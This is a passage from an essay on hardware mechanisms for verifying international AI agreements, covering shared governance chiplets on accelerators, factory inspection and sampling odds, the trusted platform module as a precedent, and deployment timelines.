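A serious flaw in a shared chiplet would affect every product that used it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that correcting flawed security hardware could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. It also doubts that the security features of current and upcoming AI chips will be robust.

Separate designs are not clearly safer, however. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. One shared design then has a 10% chance of leaving all accelerators vulnerable, while with five independent designs there is a 41% chance that at least one is flawed ($1-0.9^5$), and an owner who wants to cheat can buy accelerators that use it. Separate designs do protect better against sabotage, because an attacker who learned to shut down one design could not stop every accelerator.

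Having several suppliers helps most if each package contains chiplets from two of them. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each bloc makes its own processor to the same specification and the accelerator locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would fail unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result if they believed the blocs would not collude. The extra processor might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10%, and the circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection that both sides trusted. Either bloc could also sabotage the accelerator by making its processor give a different output.

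Accelerator makers have reasons to resist a standard chiplet. Nvidia says it designs processors, networking, security, power delivery and cooling as one system, so another company's die would disrupt its design process. Nvidia's proprietary links are also an obstacle. Rubin connects to other accelerators over NVLink and to its host processor over NVLink-C2C. A standard chiplet would need a licence and separate circuits for these links, or Nvidia would have to add a standard link.

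Space is also scarce. Petrie and Aarne note that anything placed near the compute dies and memory affects how far memory signals must travel. Ansari adds that one processor handling all of a chip's external traffic is a single point of failure, and that published work has not measured how much it would slow the accelerator. Petrie's scattered security blocks avoid the extra die and its links, but every maker would have to build thousands of them into its own circuits.

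### Who makes the chiplet?

Even if the design is trusted, the factory must be trusted too. Aarne and Petrie propose observers from each major bloc at every production site, and machines that print only the agreed design unless an international representative authorises a change. Finished dies would go to randomly chosen test sites, and customers would receive random selections, so an attacker could not send a bad batch to a particular buyer.

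Inspectors would also test a random sample of dies in detail. If $n$ dies are bad and inspectors sample a fraction $p$ of all the dies, the chance of picking at least one bad die is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Bad dies | Chance of sampling at least one, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

These figures assume that the test exposes every bad die in the sample. Detailed imaging is expensive, and if inspectors imaged only a tenth of the sample, the chance of imaging any of 1,000 bad dies would fall to about 10%. Sampling is therefore good at preventing a large secret training cluster, which needs thousands of altered chiplets, but poor at preventing model theft, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough.

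### The trusted platform module as a precedent

Many computer makers have adopted a common security part, the trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and signs records of the software a computer has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group publishes the specification, and firms such as Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton sell compatible chips. Business computers began to include TPMs in the early 2000s. Microsoft required PC makers to include one in new Windows 10 models from July 2016, and in 2021 it required one to install Windows 11. Microsoft could turn an optional part into a standard one because most PC makers depended on it.

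The TPM also needs much less integration with the rest of the computer than a governance chiplet would. It sits off the data path, stores whatever measurements the main processor sends, and cannot stop the processor from working. PC makers could add one without redesigning anything important, and a computer still runs if its TPM is unused.

The history of TPMs supports both sides of the argument about shared flaws. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon's code generated weak keys, which exposed TPMs in computers from many brands. Chips from other suppliers did not have that flaw, so having several independent designs behind a common interface limited the damage. But the same variety would have let an owner who wanted to cheat choose a weaker part.

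Processor makers later began to provide TPM functions in firmware on their main chips, which saved them a component. Researchers broke AMD's version with a voltage attack in 2023. A governance standard that specified only the interface would let chipmakers do the same and drop the separately audited die. China developed its own equivalent of the TPM with Chinese encryption algorithms, which suggests that rival states may not accept a common security part, even one with far less power over the computer than a governance chiplet would have.

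### How soon could it arrive?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If makers started at the beginning of 2027, accelerators with the new hardware would displace the others at the frontier between about September 2030 and late 2034. A ready-made chiplet could shorten the design work, especially for the second and third makers to adopt it. It would not shorten the time new accelerators take to displace old ones, and that time would grow if firms bought new hardware more slowly.

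Ansari repeats a slower estimate from Aarne, Fist and Withers that development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years. Ansari says a common requirement is possible because a few firms and countries now control advanced chip production, but worries that this control may change in about the same time.

Nobody can add a chiplet to a finished package, so quicker options would have to work outside it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofit or firmware update would take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. Physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately if governments allowed them, according to Scher and Thiergart.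 Some inspection would be necessary anyway, because old accelerators without the chiplet would remain in use. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) favours hardware oversight under an international body and lists this older hardware among the problems to solve.

Work has begun on parts of the idea. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the three flexHEG reports of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, so it is a monitor off the path. They also describe software from two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that uses keys in existing processors to sign records of how a model was trained. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip operation counting as needing research and development, partly because an earlier assessment had found no working prototypes.

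Petrie and Aarne propose a next step that would combine a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock in the network card and automatic checks of declared work, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. The project closest to a governance chiplet is an open-source guarantee processor that makers could build into a network card or use as a separate chiplet. Designing it would take 10 to 40 of those person-years.
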